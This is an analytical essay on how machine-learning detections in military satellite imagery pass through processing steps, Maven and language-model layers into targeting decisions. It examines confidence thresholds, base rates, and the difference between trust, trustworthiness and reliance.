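# Trust requirements for AI models that turn satellite data into military decisions

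## How satellite data becomes a military decision

Earth observation is the collection of images and other measurements of the Earth's surface by satellites with optical, infrared or radar sensors. Armed forces have relied on it since the reconnaissance satellites of the 1960s, and for decades people examined all the images themselves. Now machine-learning models often process an image first, marking vehicles, ships, buildings and changes, and people use the marks to produce warnings, intelligence reports and lists of targets. The product is called geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which is intelligence about places and activities drawn from imagery and location data. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is responsible for it.

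The main reason for the change is the growing volume of data. According to NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the amount of GEOINT data could triple within five to ten years as new government and commercial satellites come into full service. NGA wants machines to sift the data and analysts to spend their time on assessment.

A commander who acts on the result sees almost none of the work behind it. Some early errors become obvious later, but others make the answer wrong without leaving a visible flaw in the image or map.

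### From the request to a usable image

In a hypothetical case, a headquarters wants to know whether truck-mounted missile launchers have left a garrison and requests a satellite image of the 10-by-10-kilometre area around the site. The process has thirteen steps, from that request to the final check on its outcome, though armed forces differ in how they divide it.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What drops out |
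|---|---|---|---|
| Tasking | A question about a place | An order to a satellite: area, time, sensor, angle | Requests that lost the competition for satellite time |
| Collection | Light, heat or radar echoes | Raw sensor data | Everything outside the frame and the moment |
| Downlink | Data in the satellite's memory | Data at a ground station | Fine detail, if the compression is lossy |
| Correction | Raw sensor values | An image with comparable brightness, laid on a map | The raw values, unless somebody archives them |
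| Tiling | One very large image | Many small squares | The surroundings of each square |
| Detection and classification | Squares | Boxes, each with a class and a score | Every candidate below the threshold |
| Ground coordinates | A box in pixels | Latitude and longitude | Often the margin of error |
| Comparison | Images from two dates | A list of changes | Whatever looks the same |
| Fusion | Detections, intercepts, reports, video | One entry per object on a shared map | Duplicates and conflicting reports |
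| Target record | The entry and an analyst's judgement | A database entry: what, where, when last checked | Often the image, the score and the rejected readings |
| Target development | The record | A vetted target with a function, coordinates and a legal basis | Candidates that fail the vetting |
| Commander's decision | The target, options, expected harm | Approval, refusal or delay | The options not chosen |
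| Damage assessment | Images from before and after | A judgement on the effect | Effects that no sensor can show |

Tasking a satellite sets the time, angle and sensor for an image, which limits every later step. If launchers drive into a shed just before the image is taken, even a perfect image will show only an empty yard. "No launchers detected" doesn't mean that no launchers are there, but people can easily start to treat it that way as they pass the finding along.

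An optical sensor records reflected sunlight, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud, sending out its own pulses and building an image from the echoes it collects along the satellite's path. SAR images show roughness, slopes and metal corners instead of colour, and their distortions include showing moving vehicles in the wrong place. The software works out where an object lies along the satellite's track from a shift in the frequency of its echo. A moving vehicle adds its own shift, which displaces it in the image by about R × v / V, where R is its distance from the satellite, v its speed towards or away from the radar, and V the satellite's speed. With R at 700 kilometres, v at 10 metres per second and V at 7.5 kilometres per second, the displacement is roughly 930 metres, so a launcher moving along a road can appear to be in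 a field.

Downlink mainly adds delay, because the satellite has to wait until it passes a ground station or can reach a relay. The image then needs two kinds of correction. Radiometric correction turns the sensor's raw counts into brightness values that analysts can compare across days and sensors. Geometric correction fits the image to a terrain model so that each pixel matches a place on the ground. If the terrain model is wrong by a height h, and the satellite looked down at an angle θ from the vertical, the ground position moves by h × tan θ. A height error of 20 metres at an angle of 30 degrees shifts a building by about 12 metres, with no visible sign of the error in the image.

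The garrison image, at 30 centimetres per pixel, is about 33,000 pixels on a side, or 1.1 billion in all. Detection models generally take far smaller inputs, so software cuts the image into squares. If each square is 1,024 pixels wide and overlaps its neighbours by 128, there are 1,444 squares. The overlap means that a truck cut off at the edge of one square appears whole in the next. But each square covers ground only about 300 metres on a side, and the fence, runway or playground that an analyst would use to recognise what kind of place this is may well lie in another square.

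### Detection, confidence scores and thresholds

A detection is a model's prediction that an object of a given class is at a given place in an image. Engineers train the model on thousands of images in which labellers have drawn a box around every relevant object and named its class, such as launcher, fuel truck or aircraft. The model is a long series of multiplications and additions that use millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It converts each image into proposed boxes, with a score for each class.

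A formula called the loss then measures how far the proposals are from the labels. One common term is −ln p, where p is the model's score for the correct class, so a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.3. Another term penalises boxes that overlap poorly with the labelled ones. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats the process on the next images, many thousands of times. Finally, the engineers test the model on labelled images kept out of training.

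From this training, the model learns only which pixel patterns went with which labels, not what a launcher is for. Its list of classes is fixed, so an object outside the list either gets no box or is labelled as something similar. If the labellers mistook one type of fuel truck for a launcher, the model repeats their mistake, and the final test counts it as a success because the same people labelled the test images. NGA has produced millions of labels for its models and wants to convert analysts' routine observations into more.

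Each detection has a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score can be read as a probability only if someone has shown that it matches how often detections with that score are correct. People set the threshold, the score above which the software passes a detection on.

Suppose that a month of images of the garrison contains 260 launchers, counting each appearance. At a threshold of 0.5, the software passes on 300 detections, of which 240 are correct. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, is 80 percent, and recall, the share of real objects detected, is 92 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves 150 detections, of which 140 are correct, so precision rises to 93 percent and recall drops to 54 percent. The analyst's screen looks more trustworthy because false detections fall from 60 to 10, but the number of missed launchers rises from 20 to 120.

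### From a box in an image to a target

Software uses the corrected image to convert the box into latitude and longitude, so every shift from the earlier steps carries over into the coordinates. The coordinates have many decimal places regardless of these shifts. NGA still lists automating the accuracy of this step among its objectives.

Software compares the image with earlier ones by aligning them pixel by pixel and looking for differences, or by comparing the lists of objects detected in each. Shadows, snow and a new viewing angle all produce false changes, which analysts learn to expect. Missed changes are harder to catch. If a barracks becomes a clinic under the same roof, the images show no change, and the system records the building as a confirmed barracks.

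Fusion combines the detection with other sources, such as an intercepted radio message or an informant's report. Agreement between sources should raise confidence only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose the odds that the garrison is active start at 1 to 5, and each independent source multiplies those odds by five. Two such sources bring the odds to 5 to 1, a probability of 83 percent. If the informant had only seen last week's satellite picture, there is just one independent source and the probability is 50 percent, but the shared map shows two matching symbols in both cases.

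Someone then writes the target record, the database entry that records what a site is, where it is and when this was last checked. Much of the doubt is lost at this step because the form has no good place for it. A detection with a score of 0.71 that an analyst called "probably" a launcher garrison is entered as "launcher garrison", and anyone who opens the record a year later reads that as a plain statement.

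Target development is the staff process that turns such a location into a vetted target. Staff establish what the site is used for, refine its coordinates to the precision a weapon needs, check it against lists of protected places, estimate the harm to civilians and set out the legal basis. These checks are rigorous, but they work less well when the documents staff consult all derive from the same record, because the documents will match whether or not the record is right. The commander then receives a summary with options, in which a target supported by three independent sources can look much like one supported by a single old image.

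After a strike, analysts compare new images with old ones to judge the damage. This shows whether the weapon hit the chosen point and the building fell, but it gives little evidence about whether the target was well chosen. If a clinic was wrongly listed as a garrison, analysts can record it as a destroyed garrison, and that error can then enter the labels used to train the next model.

### Processing on board the satellite

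Satellite operators can also run the detector on the satellite and send down only its detections, rather than the full image as assumed so far. At two bytes per pixel, the garrison image takes up 2.2 gigabytes. Five hundred detections of 200 bytes each (class, coordinates, time, score) take up 100 kilobytes, about 22,000 times less, and a narrow radio link can carry them within seconds. This speed may determine whether information about mobile launchers is still useful when it arrives.

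A satellite's memory is finite, so new images may overwrite an old one before anyone downloads it. If that happens, analysts cannot check a doubtful detection against the image, rerun the detection with a lower threshold or a better model, or compare the image with later ones. An investigator who wants to know why the software reported a launcher has only a line of text to examine.

Missed objects are the worst problem because they leave nothing to check. A drone or another satellite can check a false detection, but without the full images nobody can work out how many objects the model missed.

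Designers can partly solve this by having the satellite send a small cut-out of the image around each box. Five hundred cut-outs of 256 by 256 pixels come to about 66 megabytes, or 3 percent of the full image. Analysts can then reject false detections, but the cut-outs won't show them what the model missed elsewhere in the image. To check for that, they need the satellite to send some randomly chosen squares as well, or to keep the whole image until a later pass. The same problem arises wherever a model runs far from its users. NGA, for example, plans to supply computer-vision models to the armed services for use on autonomous systems.

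### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented platform for the later steps is the American Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Staff use it to work with detections and much else. NGA Maven, which has a similar name, is a set of computer-vision models whose detections feed "multiple other platforms", according to NGA. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in surveillance footage with machine learning. The GEOINT side of that project moved to NGA in January 2023.

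Maven's inputs include intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). By March 2026 every US combatant command, the regional and functional headquarters that run operations, was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). An agreement of 1 October 2026 opened the system to all Marine Corps commands, including reserves. Previously, only selected units had access, and only over a secret-level network. Terrill reports that about 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training summit. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley* adds that Maven is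 now also used for logistics, force readiness and budget data, so a growing share of its users are not imagery analysts. The Army is preparing a standard eight-hour block of operator training, according to U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*.

Stanley publicly demonstrated the workflow in March 2026, and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) recorded his commentary. The user clicks on something on the map and, in Stanley's words, "Magically, it becomes a detection." This detection seems to be as much a person's selection as a model's claim, and the two deserve different degrees of belief. The detection moves into a workflow, where the system proposes courses of action and helps to identify the best asset for the strike. An officer selects a course of action, and the order goes out from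 the same screen. Combining steps that used to take place in separate offices, on separate software, saves a great deal of time, but it also removes the handovers at which a second person would have looked at the file afresh.

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget and the five-year plan. His memo also moves the system's administration and oversight from NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), within 30 days according to GovConWire, and puts its contracts under an existing Army agreement.

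Official pages confirm part of this. CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, the biography of the system's programme director, places her post under the Pentagon's research and engineering branch, to which CDAO belongs. NGA's undated page on GEOINT and AI lists Maven among the agency's own active programmes. Even if the page is newer than the memo, the two need not conflict, because the memo concerns the platform and not NGA's detection models. The journalist Katrina Manson observed in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) that the memo, as written, should not affect NGA's part, though she intended to check. If she is right, NGA makes the detections and another organisation runs the platform on which people act on them.

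Maven's programme-of-record status is less certain. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said in August only that the department "is continuing to evaluate programmatic options", and the biography does not mention the status. The Pentagon did raise the ceiling of Palantir's contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion in May 2025, and its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes more than $1.5 billion to widen access.

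### Language models as a further layer

Large language models now help bridge the gap between the boxes that detectors draw on images and the written reports that commanders read. Unnamed sources told the BBC that analysts reviewed satellite images and drone video in Maven, and that the data then went to Anthropic's Claude and other language models, according to *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. The sources said the models helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. It is unclear from the account whether the models received the images themselves or only text about them.

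A model that works only from text cannot check the image, so it cannot notice that a flagged object is actually a bus. It can also combine a weak detection with an old report in one fluent paragraph and drop the word "possible". The resulting text is easier to follow than its sources, but its individual claims are harder to separate and check.

The layer has also changed while in use. Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude, two people told Reuters, according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). After Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government ordered Claude removed, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move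 all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). In October it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. In an interview relayed by Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir's technology chief names models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with Nvidia's Nemotron. He also says the switch did not disrupt operations. Even without a disruption, a different model given the same instructions and reports may weigh them differently, while the screen users see looks the same as before.

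The Pentagon's Agent Network project aims to embed AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, in command-and-control systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). CDAO is running the project with the Indo-Pacific Command and plans "initial targeting agents" within the first year.

### Bought analysis, and systems outside the United States

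NGA also buys finished analysis from companies under its Luno programme. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection*, Luno A pays for unclassified computer-vision and analytic services based on commercial imagery, and the Luno B contract, worth up to $200 million, has had 13 companies on its list since January 2025. One of them, Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence), looks for changes on the Earth's surface in images from its own satellites and in optical and SAR images from other firms. In July 2026 NGA again turned to companies, seeking AI that detects changes to its base maps worldwide, according to Vance (2026), *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*.

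NGA buys lists of changes as well as imagery. ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Books $70M NGA Contract for GEGD Pro GEOINT Platform* reports that a Vantor-run portal gives more than 1.2 million users access to imagery and map data. Portal users can examine the images themselves, but a buyer of finished analysis knows the threshold, model version and sensor behind each item only if the contract requires the company to disclose them.

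NATO's own Maven system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and it can work with various AI models, including those from Meta and France's Mistral. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, citing the project director's posts, reports that the data stay on NATO servers and that the alliance built more than 50 applications on the platform during 2025. NATO has also cleared the system for its classified network, but that clearance concerns the protection of secrets and does not show whether the system's detections are correct.

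Allies differ over buying Maven for their own forces. Poland signed a contract in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the contract's value at $300 million. Germany and France have held back because they fear depending on an American supplier, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, which cites Reuters. France has its own service, Arcadia, according to a second-hand source, The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026).

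The multinational programme Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space covers the earlier steps. It pools national and commercial satellites from 18 NATO members into a "virtual constellation" named Aquila. The programme reached initial operational capability on 4 December 2025, according to *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability* (2025), an announcement by NATO's communications agency, NCIA. It now supports both the tasking of satellites and the analysis of their images. Pooling allows more frequent passes, but one detector may receive images from many different sensors, some of which may not have been in its training data.

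### Four uses and their consequences

The same detection can serve several purposes, and an error does different harm in each. Errors do the least harm in cueing, where the software points another sensor or an analyst at a place. A false alarm wastes a satellite pass or an hour of the analyst's time, and the second look normally exposes it. In warning, a detection suggests that something is about to happen. NGA's ASPEN programme serves this purpose by monitoring known sites for familiar behaviour and searching for unfamiliar behaviour elsewhere. A false alarm here can put forces on alert, and a miss can leave them open to surprise. In intelligence reporting, the harm comes slowly, as an error enters the files and later authors build on it. When a detection helps to nominate a target, a false one can lead to the deaths of people who had nothing to do with the war.

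Let F be the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. Passing a detection on is worthwhile when the probability that it is right exceeds F / (F + M). For a cue, where a miss might do twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, this threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent. Where a false alarm does a hundred times as much harm as a miss, it is about 99 percent. These figures are invented, the law of armed conflict does not reduce civilian lives to a ratio, and the rule needs a true probability, not a raw confidence score. Still, one threshold seems unlikely to suit both cases.

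This is a practical worry because a detection can move from one use to the next without anybody looking at the image again. A model tuned to miss nothing, because its output was only meant to direct a drone, fills a map with weak detections that staff later find when they open the map for another purpose. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for awareness and shared intelligence and one for command and control are "two fundamentally different things". The official said Maven had until now produced targets for people to review, but as a programme of record it could in theory go from the first kind of platform to the second, with targeting done directly on it.

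## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Cassandra Steer, a specialist in space law and security, told the Canadian House of Commons defence committee that AI processes some of the enormous amount of data from Earth observation satellites. If the results are used in military decisions, she said, "we need to know that there is sufficient trust" in the models (transcript on openparliament.ca). She doubted that people understand the risks well enough, particularly in targeting, navigation, communications and tracking an adversary's movements. She also said that AI developers and space experts have too few opportunities to work together.

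"Sufficient trust" could mean that officers feel confident enough to use the models, which an armed force could achieve simply by training officers to accept the models' output. It could also mean that the models deserve that confidence, which persuading officers cannot achieve. To decide what is sufficient, we have to distinguish trust (how confident officers feel), trustworthiness (whether the models deserve that confidence) and reliance (what officers do with the output).

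### An attitude, a property and an act

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, its actual ability to do the job, which a person's trust does not change. Reliance is the act of using the system's output without fully checking it. An analyst may trust a detector that misses half the launchers or distrust one that misses almost none.

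Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Factors such as workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own skill can interfere with this chain. An analyst with 500 detections to review in one hour has about seven seconds for each, so she will rely on the model whether she trusts it or not. For the same reason, the fact that 5,500 Marines used Maven in a single month is weak evidence that they trusted it and no evidence that it was trustworthy.

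Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call this match "calibration", though for a model the word usually means the agreement between its stated confidence and its share of correct answers. They also distinguish two kinds of specificity in trust. A user with high functional specificity trusts each part of a system separately, for instance by accepting a detector's boxes but doubting its vehicle classes. A user with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as the situation changes, for instance by lowering it after the first snow. Both are hard to maintain on a platform that shows detections, coordinates and written summaries on the same screen.

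In Lee and See's account, people base their trust on a system's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (whether they are using it as its designers intended). Trust based on purpose fails when detections from a model built to direct a drone are added to a target list. The model may perform as well as before, but its record comes from directing drones.

### The five parts of a trust requirement

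To call a model "trustworthy" without further detail is like calling a rope "strong enough" without mentioning the load. A usable requirement takes this form: this user may rely on this output, for this decision, under these conditions, on this evidence. For the launcher garrison, two such requirements might look like this, with invented entries:

| Part | Requesting a second satellite pass | Nominating the garrison as a target |
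|---|---|---|
| User | Any imagery analyst on shift | A targeting officer who knows this detector's usual errors |
| Output | A possible launcher somewhere in the square | The launcher's class, and its coordinates with a margin of error |
| Decision | Spending one satellite pass | Sending the site into target development |
| Conditions | Optical images in any season | Snow-free optical images less than a day old, from a sensor included in the test |
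| Evidence | A test in which at least one detection in ten was right | An independent test on similar sites, an analyst's own reading of the image, and a source that doesn't derive from it |

The permission lapses when any of the five parts changes. When Palantir replaced Claude with other language models inside Maven, tests of Claude's summaries were not evidence about the new models' summaries. When logistics staff gain access to a map that imagery analysts used to read, the user has changed, even if every symbol on the map is the same.

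### How probable is probable enough

The decision matters most, because it determines how sure the user has to be. Let p be the true probability that a detection is right (not its raw confidence score), C1 the cost of acting wrongly and C2 the cost of wrongly holding back. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, since it does harm only if the detection is wrong. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is therefore the better choice when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to

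p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

This extends the earlier rule for false alarms and misses to any decision. A second satellite pass is a cue, so if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for the probability that the detection is right is again about 5 percent. If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed opportunity, the threshold for a strike is 20/21, or about 95 percent. A 60 percent chance that a detection is right is therefore far more than enough for a second pass but far too low for a strike.

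A user can often check further instead of acting or holding back, and this is usually the sensible choice. Suppose that p is 90 percent and the losses are those in the strike example. Striking has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 and holding back one of 0.9, so holding back is better. But a check that settled the matter would remove the whole 0.9, so it is worth making as long as the loss from delay and effort is smaller than that.

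Weighing the harm of a missed target against the harm of a mistaken strike cannot replace a legal duty. The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is one. If the two harms alone set the required confidence, a commander who judged a launcher's escape to be as bad as hitting a clinic would need to be only 50 percent confident that the target was a launcher, and could accept even weaker evidence for a more valuable target. The law does weigh military advantage against expected harm to civilians, but that is an additional test, and passing it does not make a clinic a military objective.

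The duty to verify also requires more than the rule does. At 97 percent the rule favours striking over holding back, but if a drone overhead could check the site in ten minutes, the commander may well have to use it. The rule also adds up losses as though they all fell on one person, when C1 falls on the people in the building and most of C2 falls on the attacker's own side. The rule can show that the evidence is too weak for a strike, but it can't make a strike lawful, and the law has its own rule for cases of doubt.

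### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, define misuse as relying on automation too much, and disuse as neglecting it or using it too little. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describe a rational user as one who relies on an aid when that maximises gains or minimises losses. Misuse is then relying on the aid when ignoring it would be better, and disuse is the reverse.

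Nobody can therefore recognise misuse from behaviour alone. Given the stakes described above, striking on a 60 percent detection would be misuse, and refusing to request a second satellite pass on the same detection would be disuse. Lee and See give a civilian example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

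Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for when designers or managers automate a task without considering how well people can do the rest of it. Abuse can cause both misuse (over-reliance) and disuse (under-reliance), so an analyst may over-rely on a detector because someone else designed the analyst's job badly.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, argues that we can trust only things that have wills, because only they can have goodwill towards us. We can rely on machinery but not trust it. Katherine Hawley, in the same entry, adds that misplaced trust warrants a feeling of betrayal, and it would be odd to feel betrayed by a detector. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies such accounts to AI and objects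 to the European Commission's expert group's call for a relationship of trust with AI. He argues that AI has no emotions and cannot be held responsible, so it fails the two accounts of trust that require these things. It satisfies a third, "rational" account, but he classes that as a form of reliance. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called its guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", according to *Keep Trusting*.

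The argument depends on whether trust requires goodwill or responsibility. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, points out that people trust inanimate objects, such as a ladder to hold their weight. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust in which a person stops questioning whether something can do its job, as a climber stops thinking about whether the rope will hold. Even Jones doesn't limit trust to people. She includes firms and government bodies, and allows for artificial agents, so on her account an officer could trust NGA but not its detector.

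Much of this dispute is about what "trust" means. Lee and See's definition doesn't require goodwill, so under it an analyst can trust a detector. The five-part requirement concerns reliance, which all sides accept is possible. But Nguyen's climber shows when it is safe to stop questioning a tool. She can forget about the rope halfway up because somebody inspected it before the climb. An analyst who stops questioning a detector is justified in the same way only if somebody tested it for the way she is using it.

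The sceptics have a stronger point about responsibility. Ryan warns that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. Bryson (2018) argues in *AI & Global Governance* that nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that people remain accountable. That is a good rule for designers, but a commander with ten minutes to decide can't audit the model herself, so she has to trust the people who did.

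*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this "transitive" trust and gives an example. When the French army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in them. The army restored that confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a packed parachute chosen at random. The random choice made the jump a real test, but a very small one, because a single jump would probably not expose a machine that failed once in a thousand times. Having to jump also gave the supervisor a strong reason to be careful. People who build target detectors face no comparable risk from their mistakes.

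### Whether human control is enough

Armed forces have usually answered doubts about military AI by promising "meaningful human control", which Balis and O'Neill call "no longer an adequate response". In their view, AI influences a decision long before anyone gives an order, because it can determine what information people see without revealing what it left out. They ask whether a person who decides to kill based on data that algorithms have mined, sifted and interpreted has more agency than one who leaves the whole decision to a machine. They also expect each side in a conflict to speed up its decisions because the other does. They do not think models that explain themselves will solve the problem, because "an explanation is not a decision, but a story about a decision".

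They conclude that trust has to exist at five points: the decision to use AI for a purpose, the data, the processing, the output, and the organisation around it. The five multiply, so zero trust at one point makes the total zero, and scores of 0.9 at all five would give 0.59. This is a useful warning against concentrating on the model alone, but it isn't a measurement, because nobody has a scale for scoring trust in an organisation.

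The claim that AI shapes decisions early fits well with the thirteen steps from satellite to strike. An officer who approves a target at the end controls neither the threshold that discarded a detection nor the database form that dropped the word "probably". But this shows only that control over the last step is not enough. It could equally mean that people need more control over the earlier steps, for instance by setting thresholds separately for each use or examining a sample of the squares in which the model found nothing. Balis and O'Neill prefer to reorganise headquarters and rethink the human role, and they base this mostly on interviews and earlier literature. They acknowledge that military experience with AI is limited in many areas, and they largely leave aside the legal and ethical issues. Their point about speed also applies much less to a building that has stood in the same place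 for years than to a missile in flight.

Some of their remedies would raise trust without making anything more trustworthy. They recommend familiarity with the technology and want armed forces to share positive stories from exercises and operations. Such stories leave out the failures, so they are poor evidence. Balis and O'Neill do see the danger, noting that people who receive expert opinion are more likely to accept it than to doubt it. They suggest "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the continuing airworthiness of aircraft. I think this is the best idea in the paper, because it would make permission to rely on a system depend on fresh evidence.

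### When too little trust costs lives

People often reject help that is better than their own judgement, so distrust is not always the safe choice. In one set of experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students looked at 200 images of terrain for about three-quarters of a second each and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw an automated aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end they could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers in ten randomly chosen trials, and had to choose whether to be scored on their own answers or the aid's. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81 percent chose their own. Soldiers in combat may behave differently from students earning coupons, and the order of events also mattered, since over-reliance was the bigger problem in a related experiment that showed the aid's answer first. Still,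 good performance figures alone were not enough to make most of these students rely on the aid.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers ignore how rare the target is. Suppose that 5 of the garrison image's 1,444 squares contain launchers, and that the detector flags 95 percent of the squares with launchers and 1 percent of the others. It will flag about 5 squares correctly and 14 wrongly. An analyst who finds that three out of four flags are wrong may soon stop looking at them, even though each flag is still five times as likely to be right as it needs to be to justify a second satellite pass.

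If the flags are warnings of incoming missiles, that habit can get people killed. If 25 of 100 warnings are real, and sheltering needlessly does 1 unit of harm while ignoring a real attack does 20, then responding to every warning does 75 units of harm and ignoring them all does 500. Balis and O'Neill argue similarly for automated missile defence, judging that the risk of responding late usually exceeds the risk of an occasional accident. In one such accident, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. The operators then put people back into part of the process, but another friendly aircraft was later shot down. The case for automation is strongest in missile defence because these systems are rigorously tested, work within narrow limits, and face threats that leave people almost no time to respond.

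Relying too little on software can also kill civilians when its output is a reason not to strike. Suppose a model flags a possible playground beside a supposed barracks, which may therefore be a school. If hitting a school is 100 times as bad as pausing needlessly, a pause is justified once the chance that the building is a school exceeds about 1 percent. Staff who dismiss the flag because the last ten were wrong are applying the standard for a strike to the decision to pause, which needs hardly any proof.

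## Accuracy: the right object, place and purpose

A target record that lists a "launcher garrison" at a given latitude and longitude contains three claims: what the object is, where it is and what people use it for. Each can be wrong while the others are right. For example, an analyst may agree that a building of the recorded shape stands at the recorded coordinates, but suspect that it is a school rather than a barracks. A single figure for "accuracy" doesn't show which of the three claims somebody tested.

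### What the object is

In the plain sense, accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. This is a poor measure when the objects are rare. Suppose a region contains 100,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. A model that never reports a launcher is 99.95 percent accurate because it is right about the other 99,950 vehicles, but it is useless for finding launchers.

In an area with 50 launchers and about 100,000 other vehicles, a detector with a recall of 90 percent finds 45 of the launchers. If its false-positive rate is 1 percent, it also wrongly marks about 1,000 of the other vehicles as launchers. Only 45 of its about 1,045 detections are correct, so its precision is about 4 percent.

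The cause is the base rate, the share of launchers among all the vehicles, which here is 1 in 2,000. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

A developer who tests the same detector on 100 launchers and 100 other vehicles will get 90 correct detections and one false one, a precision of 99 percent. A buyer who is told only this figure will overestimate the detector's precision in the field, where launchers are a much smaller share of vehicles. To reach 80 percent precision there, the detector would have to falsely flag no more than about one in 9,000 other vehicles.

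Adding a second check is often easier than getting a detector that good. Suppose another sensor or analyst checks the 1,045 detections with the same recall and false-positive rate as the first detector, and makes errors independently of it. About 40 launchers and 10 other vehicles remain, which raises precision to about 80 percent. However, the two steps together miss 19 percent of the launchers, compared with 10 percent for the first detector alone.

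This improvement depends on the errors being independent. If the false alarms are mostly fuel trucks that look like launchers from above, a second model trained on the same labels may mark the same trucks again. In the worst case, all 1,000 false alarms remain and precision stays at 4 percent. Even if the second look repeats only a tenth of them, 100 remain and precision is 29 percent. Staff can measure this overlap by testing the second look on the first detector's mistakes, since its false-positive rate on vehicles in general doesn't show how many of those mistakes it would repeat.

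To calculate a false-positive rate, testers must also count everything the detector could have marked wrongly. They can do this for a list of vehicles, but not for a satellite image, where any patch of ground, roof or shadow can trigger a detection. They therefore count false alarms per square kilometre. In the earlier garrison example, the detector produced 60 false alarms in a month. If that month had 30 images of 100 square kilometres each, the rate was 0.02 per square kilometre. At that rate, a search of 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea, would produce 2,000 false alarms, and an analyst who spent a minute on each would need 33 hours to clear them.

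Some tests can't measure how often a model reports a target where there is none. MSTAR is a collection of radar images of military vehicles used to test target recognition. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes a version with 11 target types, including the T-72 tank and a bulldozer. It has 3,112 training images taken at a radar angle of 17 degrees and 2,778 test images taken at 15 degrees, and lists one serial number for each type. The test images therefore seem to show the same individual vehicles as the training images, from an angle two degrees lower. Every test image contains one of the listed targets, so the test can't show whether the model would mistake an empty field for a tank. A perfect score would show only that the model can tell 11 known vehicles apart, which is much easier than searching a province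 for them.

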